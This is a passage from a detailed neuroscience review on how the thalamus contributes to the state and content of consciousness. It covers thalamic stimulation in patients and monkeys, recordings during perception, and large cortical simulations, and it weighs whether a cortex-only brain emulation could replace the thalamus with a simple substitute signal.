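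Spontaneous recovery is the other main difficulty. All seven patients who recovered awareness in the 49-patient analysis had received their electrodes within a year of the injury, when some patients improve without stimulation. *Brain state identification and neuromodulation to promote recovery of consciousness* (van der Lande, Casas-Torremocha and colleagues, 2024) notes that patients can change category even years later. The 49-patient analysis concluded that daytime stimulation improved awareness in the short term, but it did not conclude that stimulation changed the long-term course of recovery. No randomised trial has yet been large enough to settle the matter.

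Some of the reported improvement may also be in arousal rather than awareness. The coma scale gives up to three points for arousal alone and others for reflexes and movement, so patients could gain the average of about two points without showing any new sign of awareness. *Thalamus and consciousness*, a systematic review from 2025, lists some studies in which stimulating the centromedian nucleus and the neighbouring parafascicular nucleus raised arousal while it lasted, and others in which the level of consciousness improved afterwards. In the three-patient trial, the patients' EEGs changed and their scores rose, but none regained fully conscious behaviour. The clearest recoveries of awareness are individual cases, such as the two minimally conscious patients in the early Zagreb series who later lived independently.

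The benefit depends strongly on the diagnosis. In a review that included 92 patients with thalamic or related electrodes, 74% of the minimally conscious patients responded, compared with 26% of the vegetative patients. Any treatment would probably work better in patients with less damage, but the pattern also suggests that extra thalamic activity mostly strengthens consciousness that is still present or nearly present. In a vegetative patient, the thalamic cells may be dead or cut off from the cortex, leaving little for the electrode to stimulate. Misdiagnosis is also common, so a few patients who seemed to recover awareness may already have had it.

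Two smaller recent studies do little to change this picture. In one minimally conscious patient, eight years after injury, 50 Hz stimulation increased communication between brain areas more than 130 Hz did, but it also reached more tissue. *Transcranial temporal interference stimulation of the thalamus* (2026) describes a method that needs no surgery and passes two currents of slightly different frequency through the scalp so that they interfere deep in the brain. A 40-year-old man in the early stage of a vegetative state after a cardiac arrest improved over eight weeks of stimulation, but one patient at that stage cannot show whether the treatment caused the improvement.

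### Two accounts of why it works

The central thalamus connects to several systems, so stimulating it could wake the brain in more than one way. According to *Local orchestration of distributed functional patterns supporting loss and restoration of consciousness* (2024), it receives fibres from the brainstem's arousal system and the basal ganglia, and sends fibres to the striatum and the cortex.

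On the direct-drive account, the electrode works by exciting thalamic cells that project to the cortex. The central lateral nucleus sends fibres to the top and deep layers of frontal and parietal areas, and the deep layers send fibres back. More activity in this loop would make deep-layer cells fire more. Kordas compares the macaque results with models in which diffuse thalamic input makes layer-5 cells fire in bursts. The same input could also couple their dendrites.

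The recovery of deep-layer firing only partly supports this account. Redinbaugh's team recorded "deep" cells without separating layer 5 from layer 6, and did not measure dendrites. Nobody has yet shown that thalamic stimulation wakes a monkey by recoupling its layer-5 cells.

Schiff's rival account is the mesocircuit hypothesis, which puts the basal ganglia at the centre. It explains how a brain injury could shut down a thalamus that is still partly intact:

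1. The injury kills neurons across the brain or cuts off their inputs, so the striatum receives less excitation from the cortex and thalamus.
2. Striatal cells normally inhibit the internal part of the globus pallidus. With less excitation they fall quiet, and the pallidum becomes overactive.
3. The pallidum inhibits the central thalamus, so thalamic cells also fall quiet.
4. The quiet thalamus sends less excitation to the frontal cortex and striatum, which keeps the whole circuit suppressed.

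Stimulating the thalamus breaks the cycle at step 4. It excites the frontal cortex and striatum, and the reactivated striatum can then inhibit the pallidum and so release the thalamus from inhibition. On this account, thalamic stimulation could help a patient even if the original problem was not in the thalamus.

Some patient data fit the hypothesis. Surgeons recorded far fewer active thalamic neurons in vegetative patients than in minimally conscious ones, but from only three people. Among 40 patients with electrodes, those who improved had better-preserved grey matter in the striatum. The link between low cortical complexity and a shrunken globus pallidus also fits. But these are all correlations, and a preserved striatum may indicate a milder injury.

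Redinbaugh and colleagues argue against a purely striatal route. The centromedian nucleus projects more strongly to the striatum than the central lateral nucleus does, and only weakly to the cortex. If waking depended mainly on the striatum, stimulating the centromedian nucleus should have worked better, but it worked worse. Tasserie's team, however, woke both of its monkeys by aiming at the centromedian nucleus, and saw the striatum respond. Their current also spread into the mediodorsal nucleus, which sends fibres to the prefrontal cortex, so their result doesn't show that waking depended on the striatum. The two experiments show that an electrode's position is a poor guide to which pathway caused the waking.

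An electrode also excites any nerve fibres that pass near it. Tasserie's team suggests that some of the pulses travelled backwards along fibres from the cortex to the thalamus, which would have activated cortical cells without involving thalamic cells. Other pulses may have excited arousal fibres from the brainstem. The scans also showed activity in the part of the basal forebrain that supplies the cortex with acetylcholine. The thalamus may therefore be only partly responsible for the effects of "thalamic stimulation".

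The difference between the accounts matters less for an emulation than for surgery. If the basal ganglia matter only because they control how active the thalamus is, a programmer could set that activity directly and leave the basal ganglia out. The possibility that stimulation also works by releasing acetylcholine matters more, because an emulation might need a substitute for that too.

### Waking rats with acetylcholine in the prefrontal cortex

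Dinesh Pal and colleagues (2018) woke rats without an electrode in the thalamus. They kept the rats on a constant dose of sevoflurane and infused a drug that mimics acetylcholine into the prefrontal cortex. The rats began to behave as if awake. Infusing the drug into two parts of the parietal cortex did not wake them. Noradrenaline produced a waking EEG from the prefrontal and parietal sites but no waking behaviour, so here too the EEG was a poor guide to behaviour.

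This suggests that the cortex can also be roused from anaesthesia through its own chemistry. But in Redinbaugh's monkeys, stimulating the mediodorsal nucleus, which mainly excites the prefrontal cortex, did little to wake them. If exciting the prefrontal cortex were enough, both treatments should have worked. One possible reason for the difference is that acetylcholine, besides exciting the cortex, helps to couple the dendrites of layer-5 cells. However, the experiments also differed in species, drug and dose.

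The rat experiment leaves open whether a cortex can wake without a thalamus. The prefrontal cortex sends fibres to arousal centres in the brainstem, hypothalamus and thalamus, so the drug may have woken those first, and they may then have woken the rest of the cortex. A stronger test would repeat the experiment with the higher-order thalamus inactivated. If the rats still woke, the drug could substitute for thalamic input to some extent. If they did not, the prefrontal cortex probably wakes the rest of the cortex through the thalamus.

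### What a pulse train replaces

A 50 Hz pulse train contains almost no information. It has one frequency and one strength, and it ignores what the cortex is doing. That makes it tempting to conclude that an open-loop stand-in would be enough for an emulated cortex. The notation from the first section shows why this does not follow. A thalamus with state *y* receives cortical output *O* and sensory signals *s*, and supplies the cortex with input *I*. An electrode adds a pulse *p*:

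*y*(t+1) = *k*(*O*(t), *s*(t), *y*(t), *p*(t)),  *I*(t) = *h*(*y*(t)).

The pulse does not depend on cortical activity, but the input to the cortex still does, because *y* depends on *O*. The loop therefore stays closed. An open-loop substitute for the thalamus would set *I*(t) = *p*(t) and omit *y*. None of the macaque experiments tested this. The pulses may have worked by making thalamic cells excitable enough to respond to the cortex again, in which case they repaired the loop rather than replacing it.

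The listening test illustrates the difference between the conscious state and its content. The tones reached the auditory cortex through the ordinary sensory relay, which the electrode did not replace. Stimulation provided something that the state needed, and may have made the monkeys able to notice the tones, while the rest of the thalamus went on delivering the content.

Still, the results give some support to using a simple stand-in for the thalamus. An electrode forces many cells to fire together, very unlike their normal activity, yet the monkeys opened their eyes, moved and regained a cortical response to changes in a pattern. The cortex apparently tolerates a badly distorted signal from the central thalamus. If every thalamic spike had to arrive at exactly the right moment, stimulation this crude should have made things worse.

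The incomplete recovery is also limited evidence against a stand-in for the thalamus, because propofol continued to strengthen inhibition throughout the brain while the electrode was on. The low firing rates may therefore reflect the drug rather than a defect in the pulses. An emulated cortex would have no drug to overcome, but it would also lack the intact thalamus that made the pulses effective.

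The staring spells suggest that an engineer could make an emulation worse by choosing the wrong rhythm. But they came from adding pulses to a healthy thalamus that was already supplying normal input. A cortex without any thalamic input might respond differently to 10 Hz, and might benefit from it. To test this in an animal, researchers would have to silence the cells of the central thalamus and then drive the ends of their fibres in the cortex with the same pulses. If the animal woke, this would show that the cortex can use a thalamic signal that does not depend on its own activity.

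## What thalamic activity carries during perception

A train of identical pulses can rouse an anaesthetised monkey, so controlling the state of consciousness may take very little information, but controlling its content would take more. If thalamic activity helps determine whether someone sees a face or a house, a replacement for the thalamus would have to supply signals that vary from moment to moment and between cortical areas.

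Recordings of the thalamus can help distinguish these roles. If it only sets the state, its activity should vary with a person's alertness but not with what they see. If it helps fix the content, its activity should differ between percepts. It might also act as a gate, sending a brief signal that lets a stimulus into awareness without specifying what the stimulus is. In that case, an emulation's substitute for the thalamus would need accurate timing but little information about the stimulus.

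### Electrodes in the human thalamus

Fang, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Human high-order thalamic nuclei gate conscious perception through the thalamofrontal loop*, recorded from the thalamus and prefrontal cortex at the same time in five men who had electrodes implanted to treat severe headaches that drugs did not relieve. The men looked at a central point while a striped pattern, or grating, appeared briefly to one side. Some gratings were obvious, others were so faint that the men noticed only about half of them, and on some trials there was no grating. The men reported whether they had seen a grating by moving their eyes, a movement they could not prepare until after a delay.

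Thalamic activity differed between trials when a man noticed a grating and trials when he didn't, starting about 200 milliseconds after the grating appeared. The difference came earlier and was larger in the intralaminar and medial nuclei than in the ventral nuclei or the prefrontal cortex. A slow rhythm (2 to 8 Hz) in the intralaminar and medial nuclei also seemed to drive the prefrontal cortex, where faster activity rose and fell in time with it.

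Fang and colleagues could decode from the recordings whether the men noticed a grating more accurately than they could decode its contrast, the direction of the eye movement or its reaction time. One would expect this if the thalamus acts as a gate. But the men saw only gratings, so the experiment could not show whether the thalamus distinguishes one kind of object from another. The team suggests that the thalamus allows the experience to occur and the cortex supplies its richness. In a 2025 letter, *Neural mechanism of conscious perception for potential clinical applications*, Wang, Yu and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, go further and call these nuclei the true "gatekeepers" of conscious perception.

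This claim is stronger than the recordings support. Doctors placed the electrodes where treatment required, as Dolan (2025) notes in *Neuroscientists identify key gatekeeper of human consciousness*, so the team may have missed important regions. More seriously, thalamic activity was early only compared with activity in the prefrontal cortex. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a 2026 review of recordings from inside the human brain, describes a study in which activity in higher visual areas differed between recognised and unrecognised pictures after only 150 milliseconds. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but awareness of the gratings may have begun in the visual cortex before reaching the thalamus.

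The neuroscientist Liad Mudrik raised another doubt in Scientific American's *Scientists Identify a Brain Structure That Filters Consciousness*, asking whether the task captured experience or only attention to the stimulus. Even before the grating appeared, the nuclei were more synchronised on trials in which the man went on to notice it, which suggests that the thalamic difference partly reflected how ready he was to see something.

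*Rhythmic interactions between the mediodorsal thalamus and prefrontal cortex* reports a similar effect in six patients. The phase of slow rhythms in both structures predicted whether a patient would detect a stimulus, and the thalamus statistically mediated the prefrontal rhythm's contribution. This readiness to detect a stimulus is more a feature of state than of content, though it varies from second to second.

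### Seeing without reporting

People who report noticing a stimulus must also decide, remember and prepare to move. *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks* (Kronemer, Aksen and colleagues, 2022) describes two experiments that address this confound.

In the first study, seven patients with electrodes in or near the intralaminar nuclei looked for faint faces and reported the ones they saw. Seen faces produced a thalamic response that began at about 250 milliseconds and peaked at about 430, but unseen faces did not. One patient showed a similar response to faint sounds. The thalamic response peaked later than two early signals of awareness in the scalp EEG, so it did not come first in this task. The patients had too little time to repeat the test without reporting what they saw.

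The second experiment removed the report but used functional MRI in healthy volunteers. It worked as follows:

1. Faint faces appeared in different parts of a screen, and each volunteer had to report only those in certain positions.
2. When volunteers reported seeing a face, their pupils widened, they blinked more and they made fewer tiny eye movements. A computer program learned to recognise this pattern.
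3. The program then used the volunteers' eyes to judge whether they had seen the faces that they did not have to report.

Thalamic activity rose when volunteers saw a face, and its time course was the same whether or not they had to report it. Several cortical areas responded more strongly or for longer when they did have to report. Functional MRI tracks blood flow over seconds, so it cannot show whether this thalamic rise was the same event as the patients' quarter-second response.

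The program may partly have detected heightened arousal, since wide pupils are a sign of it. When the team used the program to sort the blank intervals between faces into "perceived" and "not perceived", the thalamus was also more active in the "perceived" intervals, although there was nothing to see, while a face-processing area of the visual cortex was not. The thalamic response to unreported faces remained after the team removed activity linked to the eye measures, which suggests that arousal was not the whole explanation.

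Levinson, Podvalny and colleagues (2021), in *Cortical and subcortical signatures of conscious object recognition*, tested content more directly. They showed 25 people faint pictures of faces, animals, houses and manufactured objects. The thalamus responded to all of them, but more strongly when people recognised the object. For recognised pictures, the researchers could identify the category from activity in every cortical network that responded, including one that became less active. They could not identify it from activity in the thalamus or any other structure below the cortex.

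This is the best human evidence that the thalamus tracks whether someone recognises an object but does not represent which object it is. But failing to decode the object's identity from thalamic activity is weak evidence that the thalamus doesn't represent it, because the thalamus is small and neurons that respond to different objects may lie so close together that a scanner averages their signals.

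### A disk that disappears from awareness

Wilke, Mueller and Leopold (2009), in *Neural activity in the visual thalamus reflects perceptual suppression*, used electrodes to record single neurons in two macaques during an illusion. A bright disk appeared off to one side, and two seconds later a pattern appeared around it. The disk stayed on the screen, but on some trials the monkey pulled a lever to report that it had vanished. The monkeys reported this more often when the pattern was denser.

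When monkeys stopped seeing a disk, neurons in the pulvinar changed their firing even though the light reaching the eye was the same. Some fired more and others less. Neurons in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay for vision, followed what was on the screen and not what the monkeys reported seeing. The pulvinar neurons still changed their firing when the monkeys watched without reporting. Slower electrical activity dropped throughout the visual thalamus during the task but not when the monkeys only watched, so the drop may have had more to do with the task than with seeing.

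The result shows that the pulvinar's activity can follow a percept, but not that it helps create one. Layer-5 cells in the visual cortex drive the pulvinar, so if the cortex alone determined whether the disk was visible, pulvinar neurons would probably reflect the outcome anyway. Wilke's team would have had to silence the pulvinar to tell these possibilities apart.

### Two images competing for one view

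In binocular rivalry, each eye sees a different image and perception switches between them every few seconds. Rivalry is useful for studying the content of perception because both images are always present and the viewer is always seeing something. A general rise in alertness should not favour one image over the other.

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical and fine-scale mechanisms of binocular rivalry for conscious perception*, compared rivalry with a "replay" in which the images physically alternated. During replay, the parts of the lateral geniculate nucleus that respond more to one eye than the other followed the change of eye as strongly as the primary visual cortex did. During rivalry, their activity did not differ significantly according to which eye's image the viewer saw, although activity in the primary visual cortex did.

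In another experiment, one eye was shown a grey grating and the other a red and green one. Parts of the pulvinar that preferred one of the gratings became more active when the viewer perceived that grating. This is hard to explain as a pure state signal, since the activity depended on which grating the viewer perceived. In the lateral geniculate nucleus, only the part that preferred the coloured grating behaved this way. The effect there was large relative to that in the primary visual cortex and about the same size as in a higher visual area, so Qian's team suspects that it came from cortical feedback.

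The published version of the study, *Mesoscale cortical mechanisms of perceptual conflict resolution in binocular rivalry* (2025), attributes the resolution of rivalry to inhibition within the primary visual cortex and feedback from the parietal cortex. On that account, the cortex determines which image is perceived, and the pulvinar may only receive the result.

Yildirim and Schneider (2023), in *Neural Dynamics during Binocular Rivalry*, scanned three people and found that the eye-specific regions of the visual relay followed perception about as strongly in rivalry as when the images really changed. This conflicts with single-neuron recordings, probably because the scans measure blood flow, which partly reflects the input that neurons receive, and that input may change without altering how often they fire. *Contextual Modulation of Feedforward Inputs to Primary Visual Cortex* cites an experiment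 in monkeys in which blood flow and firing in the primary visual cortex diverged widely during one illusion. The same caution applies to scans of the pulvinar, but Wilke's recordings show that firing changes there too.

### State signals in mice

Evidence from mice favours a simpler role for the thalamus. *Higher-order thalamic input to cortex selectively conveys state information* (2025) compared two inputs to a higher visual area by imaging the ends of their fibres. Fibres from lower visual areas of the cortex carried robust visual information, while those from the higher-order visual thalamus, the rodent counterpart of the pulvinar, carried information about how aroused the animal was.

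If this were true of all higher-order thalamic input, a stand-in could be very simple. In the notation used earlier, the input to cortical area *i* would be roughly

*I*<sub>i</sub>(t) = *a*<sub>i</sub> · *m*(t),

where *m* is a single level of arousal and *a*<sub>i</sub> is how strongly the thalamus affects that area. An engineer could choose *m* in advance without consulting the emulated cortex. The mouse whisker experiments are compatible with this, since silencing POm made faint touches harder to detect, as turning down a general boost would.

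Whyte and colleagues argue that matrix cells seem unable to carry precise content, because their fibres spread widely and connect to layer-5 cells whose dendrites also branch broadly. Core cells have more targeted connections, so they are better suited to carrying it.

However, the mouse result comes from one pathway into one area, and arousal alone cannot explain the primate findings, because a single value of *m* cannot favour a red and green grating over a grey one. The species may differ, or the pulvinar may carry both kinds of signal through different cells. *A thalamic perspective of (un)consciousness in pharmacological and pathological states in humans* offers a clue that one nucleus can matter to both state and content. In 16 volunteers who lost consciousness under anaesthesia, the pulvinar's links with the rest of the brain changed more than those of any other thalamic nucleus, but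 in 22 patients with disorders of consciousness, those of a ventral nucleus changed most.

### Changing the thalamus to change perception

Interventions can show whether thalamic activity affects perception or only accompanies it. One method uses focused ultrasound, which can alter activity deep in the brain without surgery. In *Role of thalamus in human conscious perception revealed by low-intensity focused ultrasound* (2025), researchers aimed it at four parts of the thalamus in healthy people who were trying to see faint images. They analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can see something from how willing they are to say that they saw it:

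*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),  *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

*H* is the proportion of real stimuli that a person reports, *F* is the proportion of false alarms, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. *d*′ is sensitivity, and *c* is the criterion for saying yes. Someone who reports 50% of faint images and has 10% false alarms has a *d*′ of about 1.3. If those figures rise to 69% and 22%, *d*′ hardly changes, and the person has become readier to say yes. If hits rise to 69% but false alarms stay at 10%, *d*′ rises to about 1.8. The mice that licked more often when light excited their dendrites may have become more sensitive or just readier to lick.

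Ultrasound aimed at the lower front part of the thalamus improved object recognition when it was on for a large share of the time. This is evidence that the thalamus influences perception in awake people, but it does not show that the thalamus supplies content, because a general increase in cortical excitability could also make faint objects easier to recognise. The location is somewhat surprising because Fang's team found weaker responses in the ventral nuclei, though the two studies may not have reached the same ones.

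Eye movements are the clearest case of specific information passing through the thalamus. People and monkeys move their eyes three or four times a second, yet the world does not seem to jump. Whyte and colleagues explain that a copy of each movement command travels from the superior colliculus, through the mediodorsal nucleus, to a frontal area that helps control the eyes. Just before the eye moves, neurons there shift the part of the visual field they respond to. When researchers silenced the relevant mediodorsal cells in monkeys, this shift failed and perception related to the movement got worse, but the eyes still moved normally.

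A uniform signal could not replace this one, which depends on the direction of each movement. But the information originates in the colliculus, so a cortex-only emulation might need only the movement command, delivered to the right place at the right time, and not a model of the mediodorsal cells. An emulation without moving eyes might not need the command either.

Electrical stimulation of the mid-thalamus can also change what awake people experience, according to *Electrophysiological Brain Connectivity and Subjective States Evoked by Electrical Stimulation*. But in the same study, some brain regions sent stronger signals to the mid-thalamus than they received from it, so influence may often run opposite to the direction Fang's team found.

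### Does the thalamus unify experience?

Whyte and colleagues also propose that the thalamus helps to make experience unified. People see a scene as a whole, although different cortical areas process its colour, shape and movement. In their account, the bottleneck forces the thalamus to compress cortical activity, which keeps broad patterns but loses detail. Thalamic fibres then spread the compressed version over many cortical areas, giving them a common summary that may contribute to the unified "gist" of a scene.

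A simple linear model shows what compression does. Let *x* be the activity of *N* cortical cells and *y* that of *n* thalamic cells, with *n* much smaller than *N*. If *W* describes the connections down to the thalamus and *V* those back up, then

*y* = *Wx*,  *I* = *Vy* = *VWx*.

The returned signal *I* can vary in at most *n* independent ways, however many cortical cells there are. Suppose four cortical cells project to a single thalamic cell that averages them. The activity patterns (8, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both average 2, so the thalamus returns 2 to all four cells in each case. Each cell receives a signal that depends on all the others, but the original pattern can't be recovered from that signal.

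The anatomy behind the argument is reasonably secure, but there is much less support for the idea that a shared summary helps to unify experience. In people doing demanding tasks, thalamic activity coincides with periods when cortical networks work together in simpler, more integrated patterns. The relative activity of genes that distinguish core from matrix cells also varies with similar cortical patterns. These are correlations, and Whyte and colleagues acknowledge that the brain scans cannot show whether core or matrix cells are responsible. They also say that such a compressed signal could not resemble the rich detail of vision.

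Damage to the pulvinar can disrupt binding, the joining of features into objects, and can make people neglect one side of space. Both are changes in content, and the disrupted binding is close to what the argument predicts. But a person who combines features wrongly may still have a unified experience. A stronger test would block the thalamic return signal while leaving the cortex awake, and check whether people could still relate what they perceived in different places or through different senses.

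The argument also has a gap. Cortical areas are densely interconnected, and one that receives converging input would compress it too, so the argument holds only if the thalamus does something those connections cannot. Even then, it does not favour a detailed model of the thalamus. If the thalamus discards detail, a stand-in could do the same, and a closed-loop one with a modest number of summary variables might be enough.

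### Smell as a test case

Almost all sensory signals reach the cortex through the thalamus, but smell is an exception, as *Toward a Neurobiological Model of Gestalt Confluence* notes. Fibres from the olfactory bulb run directly to the olfactory cortex. Since people consciously experience smells, a thalamic relay cannot be a general requirement for conscious sensory content.

Someone who thinks consciousness requires the thalamus can reply that the thalamus matters for its loops with the cortex, not as a relay. The olfactory cortex sends signals to the mediodorsal nucleus, which connects with the prefrontal cortex, so a smell may become conscious only once it enters that loop. To test this, researchers would need to find out whether people with damage to the mediodorsal nucleus on both sides still notice smells, not just whether they can name them. Dendritic integration theory needs a similar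 reply, because it depends on layer-5 cells, which the three-layered olfactory cortex lacks. Its supporters could argue that people become aware of a smell when its signal reaches six-layered cortex.

Smell is also weak evidence about whether the cortex can stay awake without a thalamus, because everyone who reports a smell has a working thalamus that may be keeping the rest of the cortex awake. In some of the children who had a hemispherotomy, smell fibres still reached the isolated cortex, yet it produced slow waves, so a route for sensory content is not enough to give the cortex a waking rhythm.

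For a cortex-only emulation, smell would be the easiest sense to provide. An engineer could feed simulated signals from the olfactory bulb straight into the olfactory cortex, as the living brain does, without imitating a thalamic relay. If the emulation responded normally to smells but not to sights, the missing visual relay would be a likely cause. If it responded normally to neither, the cause would more likely be its overall state or the higher-order loops.

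## Simulated cortex with and without a thalamus

In a computer model, researchers can remove the thalamus without disturbing anything else or replace it with a signal of their choosing, neither of which is possible in a living animal. They have simulated an entire mouse cortex with no thalamus, and human-sized networks that include a rough version of one, but these simulations mainly demonstrate computing power. Smaller models provide better evidence about whether a substitute for the thalamus could work. In two of them, simple changes to the excitability and coordination of cortical cells restore several features of waking activity, which favours a simple substitute.

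### A whole mouse cortex without a thalamus

In November 2025, a team led by Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle and Tadashi Yamazaki of Japan's University of Electro-Communications presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions. It ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Arkhipov told GeekWire that the program divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments and takes at most 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time.

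The model produces spontaneous activity like that of a resting cortex, but this is not yet evidence that a cortex works normally without a thalamus. Arkhipov describes the result as a demonstration of technical feasibility and warns that this does not make such a model "complete or accurate". The model has no plasticity (the ability of connections to change), no arousal chemicals and no detailed sensory input. Its wiring follows general rules drawn from many mice, so it does not emulate any one animal's cortex.

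The simulated mouse cortex still needed a substitute for the missing thalamic input. The team used a simulator called Neulite, which, according to its *Specifications and Limitations*, accepts only constant current as outside input. It cannot read in recorded spike trains, and it has no "virtual" cells to represent neurons outside the model. Unless the team modified Neulite for this run, they presumably drove the cortex with steady current, the simplest open-loop substitute for thalamic input.

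Neulite supports only one type of detailed neuron, the perisomatic model. The Allen Institute's *Perisomatic Single Neurons* explains that this type copies the shape of a real neuron but places the ion channels at the cell body. Although each neuron has hundreds of compartments, a layer-5 cell without calcium channels in its apical dendrites cannot start a calcium spike there. According to dendritic integration theory, this cortex could not support consciousness whatever input it received, so adding a thalamus would not help.

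### Human-sized networks

RIKEN, the Japanese research institute that helped develop Fugaku, has run a much larger but simpler model that does include a thalamus. According to RIKEN's *Fugaku Showcase* (2026), the model has 45 billion neurons in the cortex, thalamus and cerebellum, and it reproduced the beta and gamma rhythms of a resting brain.

Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons, the usual estimate for a whole human brain, on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. They divided the brain into small blocks called voxels and gave each one neurons in proportion to its grey matter on MRI scans. They used diffusion scans, which trace bundles of nerve fibres, to set how likely neurons in one voxel were to connect with those in another.

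| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Thalamus | Activity at rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | None | Spontaneous firing |
| Human scale, Fugaku | 45 billion | 35 trillion | Included | Beta and gamma rhythms |
| Human scale, LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Only as part of the regions below the cortex | Steady, irregular firing |

These runs do not show what a thalamus adds, because they also differ in species, neuron type and wiring. A fair comparison would run the same model with and without its thalamus.

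Simulations that include a thalamus have also needed artificial input. In a related model of the cortex, basal ganglia, cerebellum and thalamus, RIKEN researchers adjusted the connections between regions and the level of random background noise until the resting activity looked right. In the LineShine model, every neuron receives random spikes that represent influences the model leaves out.

The LineShine model's thalamus is also very coarse. The cortex has 18,432 voxels for 16 billion neurons, or fewer than 900,000 neurons per voxel. The rest of the brain, including the cerebellum, has 1,536 voxels for 70 billion neurons, an average of about 46 million per voxel. That makes it hard to separate the thalamus's 30 or more nuclei, and Feng and colleagues do not describe separate core and matrix cells.

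### Stimulating a simulated thalamus

*The non-specific matrix thalamus facilitates the cortical information processing modes* (Müller, Munn and colleagues, 2023) presents a model built to study the thalamus's role. It has only 400 cortical patches, and it tracks the average firing rate of each population of cells instead of individual spikes. Each patch has an excitatory and an inhibitory population and is paired with its own core, matrix and reticular cells in the thalamus. Core cells send signals back to their own patch, while matrix cells reach all the patches. Maps of gene activity determine how much core and matrix input each patch receives.

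To imitate propofol, they made every inhibitory signal last longer without making it stronger. This reduced coherence between a frontal and a parietal area, as propofol did in Redinbaugh's monkeys. The model's activity also became less varied and less sensitive to disturbance.

They then stimulated the matrix cells at either the thalamic site with the highest proportion of them or the site with the lowest. Stimulating the matrix-rich site raised cortical firing to 2.98 spikes a second, close to the waking rate of 3.25, while stimulating the matrix-poor site raised it only to 2.40. The sites differed more on transfer entropy, which measures how far one area's past activity helps to predict another's future activity. Transfer entropy was 0.17 in the waking model and 0.08 under simulated propofol. Stimulating the matrix-rich site raised it to 0.21, above the waking value, but stimulating the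 matrix-poor site raised it only to 0.09.

The researchers stimulated matrix cells at both sites, so the result compares locations and does not show that matrix cells restore waking activity while core cells do not. The matrix-rich site corresponds roughly to the central lateral nucleus and the matrix-poor site to the centromedian nucleus, so the result fits Redinbaugh's experiments better than Tasserie's.

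Neurons smooth out rapid pulses, so Müller and colleagues modeled the pulse train as a constant input. The loop stayed closed, as it did in the monkeys, so the model does not show that steady stimulation could replace the thalamus. Above a certain input strength, the model went into a seizure-like state of runaway firing.

One of their conclusions does support using a substitute for the thalamus. They compare matrix input to a temperature control that keeps the cortex near a tipping point, where small signals can spread widely without setting off a seizure. They predict a similar effect from the locus coeruleus, the brainstem nucleus that supplies the cortex with noradrenaline, and other structures with diffuse fibres could also have it. If the thalamus matters mainly as one of several such controls, an emulation may not need its particular circuitry.

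The model matches real brains only moderately well. The pattern of correlations between its cortical areas correlated at 0.44 with the pattern in human brain scans, which means it accounts for about a fifth of the variance. Müller and colleagues add that a model can be used to propose a mechanism but not to rule out mechanisms it omits.

### The thalamus as two settings

A second model contains no thalamic cells. Munn, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Neuronal connected burst cascades bridge macroscale adaptive signatures across arousal states*, simulated a sheet of layer-5 cells with two compartments each, like the toy cell in the earlier worked example. If the apical input over the previous 25 milliseconds passes a threshold, the cell switches from single spikes to bursts. Identical random noise drives the network under every condition, and the researchers vary only two settings:

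- β is the strength of dendritic coupling. At 0 the cells never burst, and at 1 every spike belongs to a burst.
- σ is the distance over which neighbouring cells share the same apical input. Diffuse input, such as that from matrix cells or the locus coeruleus, raises σ, while targeted input lowers it.

Average firing rose from 2 spikes a second without coupling to 30 at full coupling. The complexity of the activity was greatest when coupling was fairly strong and apical input was widely shared. Integrated information, an estimate of the information a network carries beyond what its parts carry separately, peaked at about half of full coupling, when the network produced both single spikes and bursts. The researchers then compared these patterns with recordings from two macaques as they fell asleep and woke, and from people who were awake, dreaming or anaesthetised.

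Stronger coupling also made the simulated spectrum flatter, with relatively more power at high frequencies. The children's disconnected hemispheres changed in the opposite direction, with slow activity coming to dominate. This suggests that lost coupling could explain part of the slowing in isolated cortex, although missing excitation would explain it too.

This is encouraging for a cortex-only emulation because the entire contribution of the thalamus reduces to two settings. However, noradrenaline, acetylcholine and feedback from other cortical areas can raise β as well as thalamic input can, and the model does not show which of them matters most in a living brain. The network also has no sensory input, so it can only address the state of consciousness, not its contents.

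### What the loop might add

Whyte, Müller and colleagues' model of the whisker experiments does deal with perception. The researchers applied it to visual rivalry without changing its parameters, and the thalamic input that let layer-5 cells burst also helped determine which of two images was dominant. This result shows that a thalamocortical loop can produce rivalry, but not that rivalry depends on one. The brain scans of rivalry described earlier pointed to the cortex instead.

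Recordings and simulations suggest that the loop carries information in both directions. Toker and colleagues, in *Criticality supports cross-frequency cortical-thalamic information transfer during conscious states* (2024), found that slow waves in either the cortex or the thalamus carried information that appeared in fast gamma activity in the other. This exchange weakened under propofol and during generalised seizures, and grew stronger under a psychedelic drug. Their simulations suggest that it depends on slow activity staying near the boundary between stability and chaos. An open-loop stand-in for the thalamus could send information to the cortex but could not receive any. Whether losing the signal from cortex to thalamus would matter is unclear, since the exchange might accompany consciousness without being necessary for it.

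Munn, Müller and colleagues, in *Neural selection in corticothalamocortical loops* (2026), give a reason to think it would. They propose, without running a simulation, that groups of cortical cells compete for influence through the thalamus. Differences among cells provide variety, the reticular nucleus suppresses the weaker groups, and bursts from layer-5 cells help the stronger groups persist. They predict that inhibiting the reticular nucleus would make an animal's choices less precise without abolishing them.

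Another prediction is that selection should get worse if all layer-5 cells have the same burst threshold or if thalamic projections are uniform. The decline should be proportional to the variety lost, even if the average stays the same. On this account, replacing the thalamus in a simulation with one well-chosen average signal would get the excitability right and the selection wrong. Nobody has yet tested the prediction. The same review also stresses that different circuits can produce equivalent dynamics, so a stand-in might achieve the same selection by other means.

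### Stand-ins in order of detail

The possible substitutes run from a single number to a complete model.

1. **Constant drive** gives each cell a steady current. It might make the cells excitable enough to end the slow waves of isolated cortex, but it could not provide timing, variation or a response to anything the cortex does.

2. **Random spikes** give each cell an irregular input with a chosen average rate. The neurons would then fluctuate more naturally than under constant drive. If every cell received its own independent spikes, though, the fluctuations would largely cancel out across the cortex, unlike the input from matrix cells, which reaches many cells at once.

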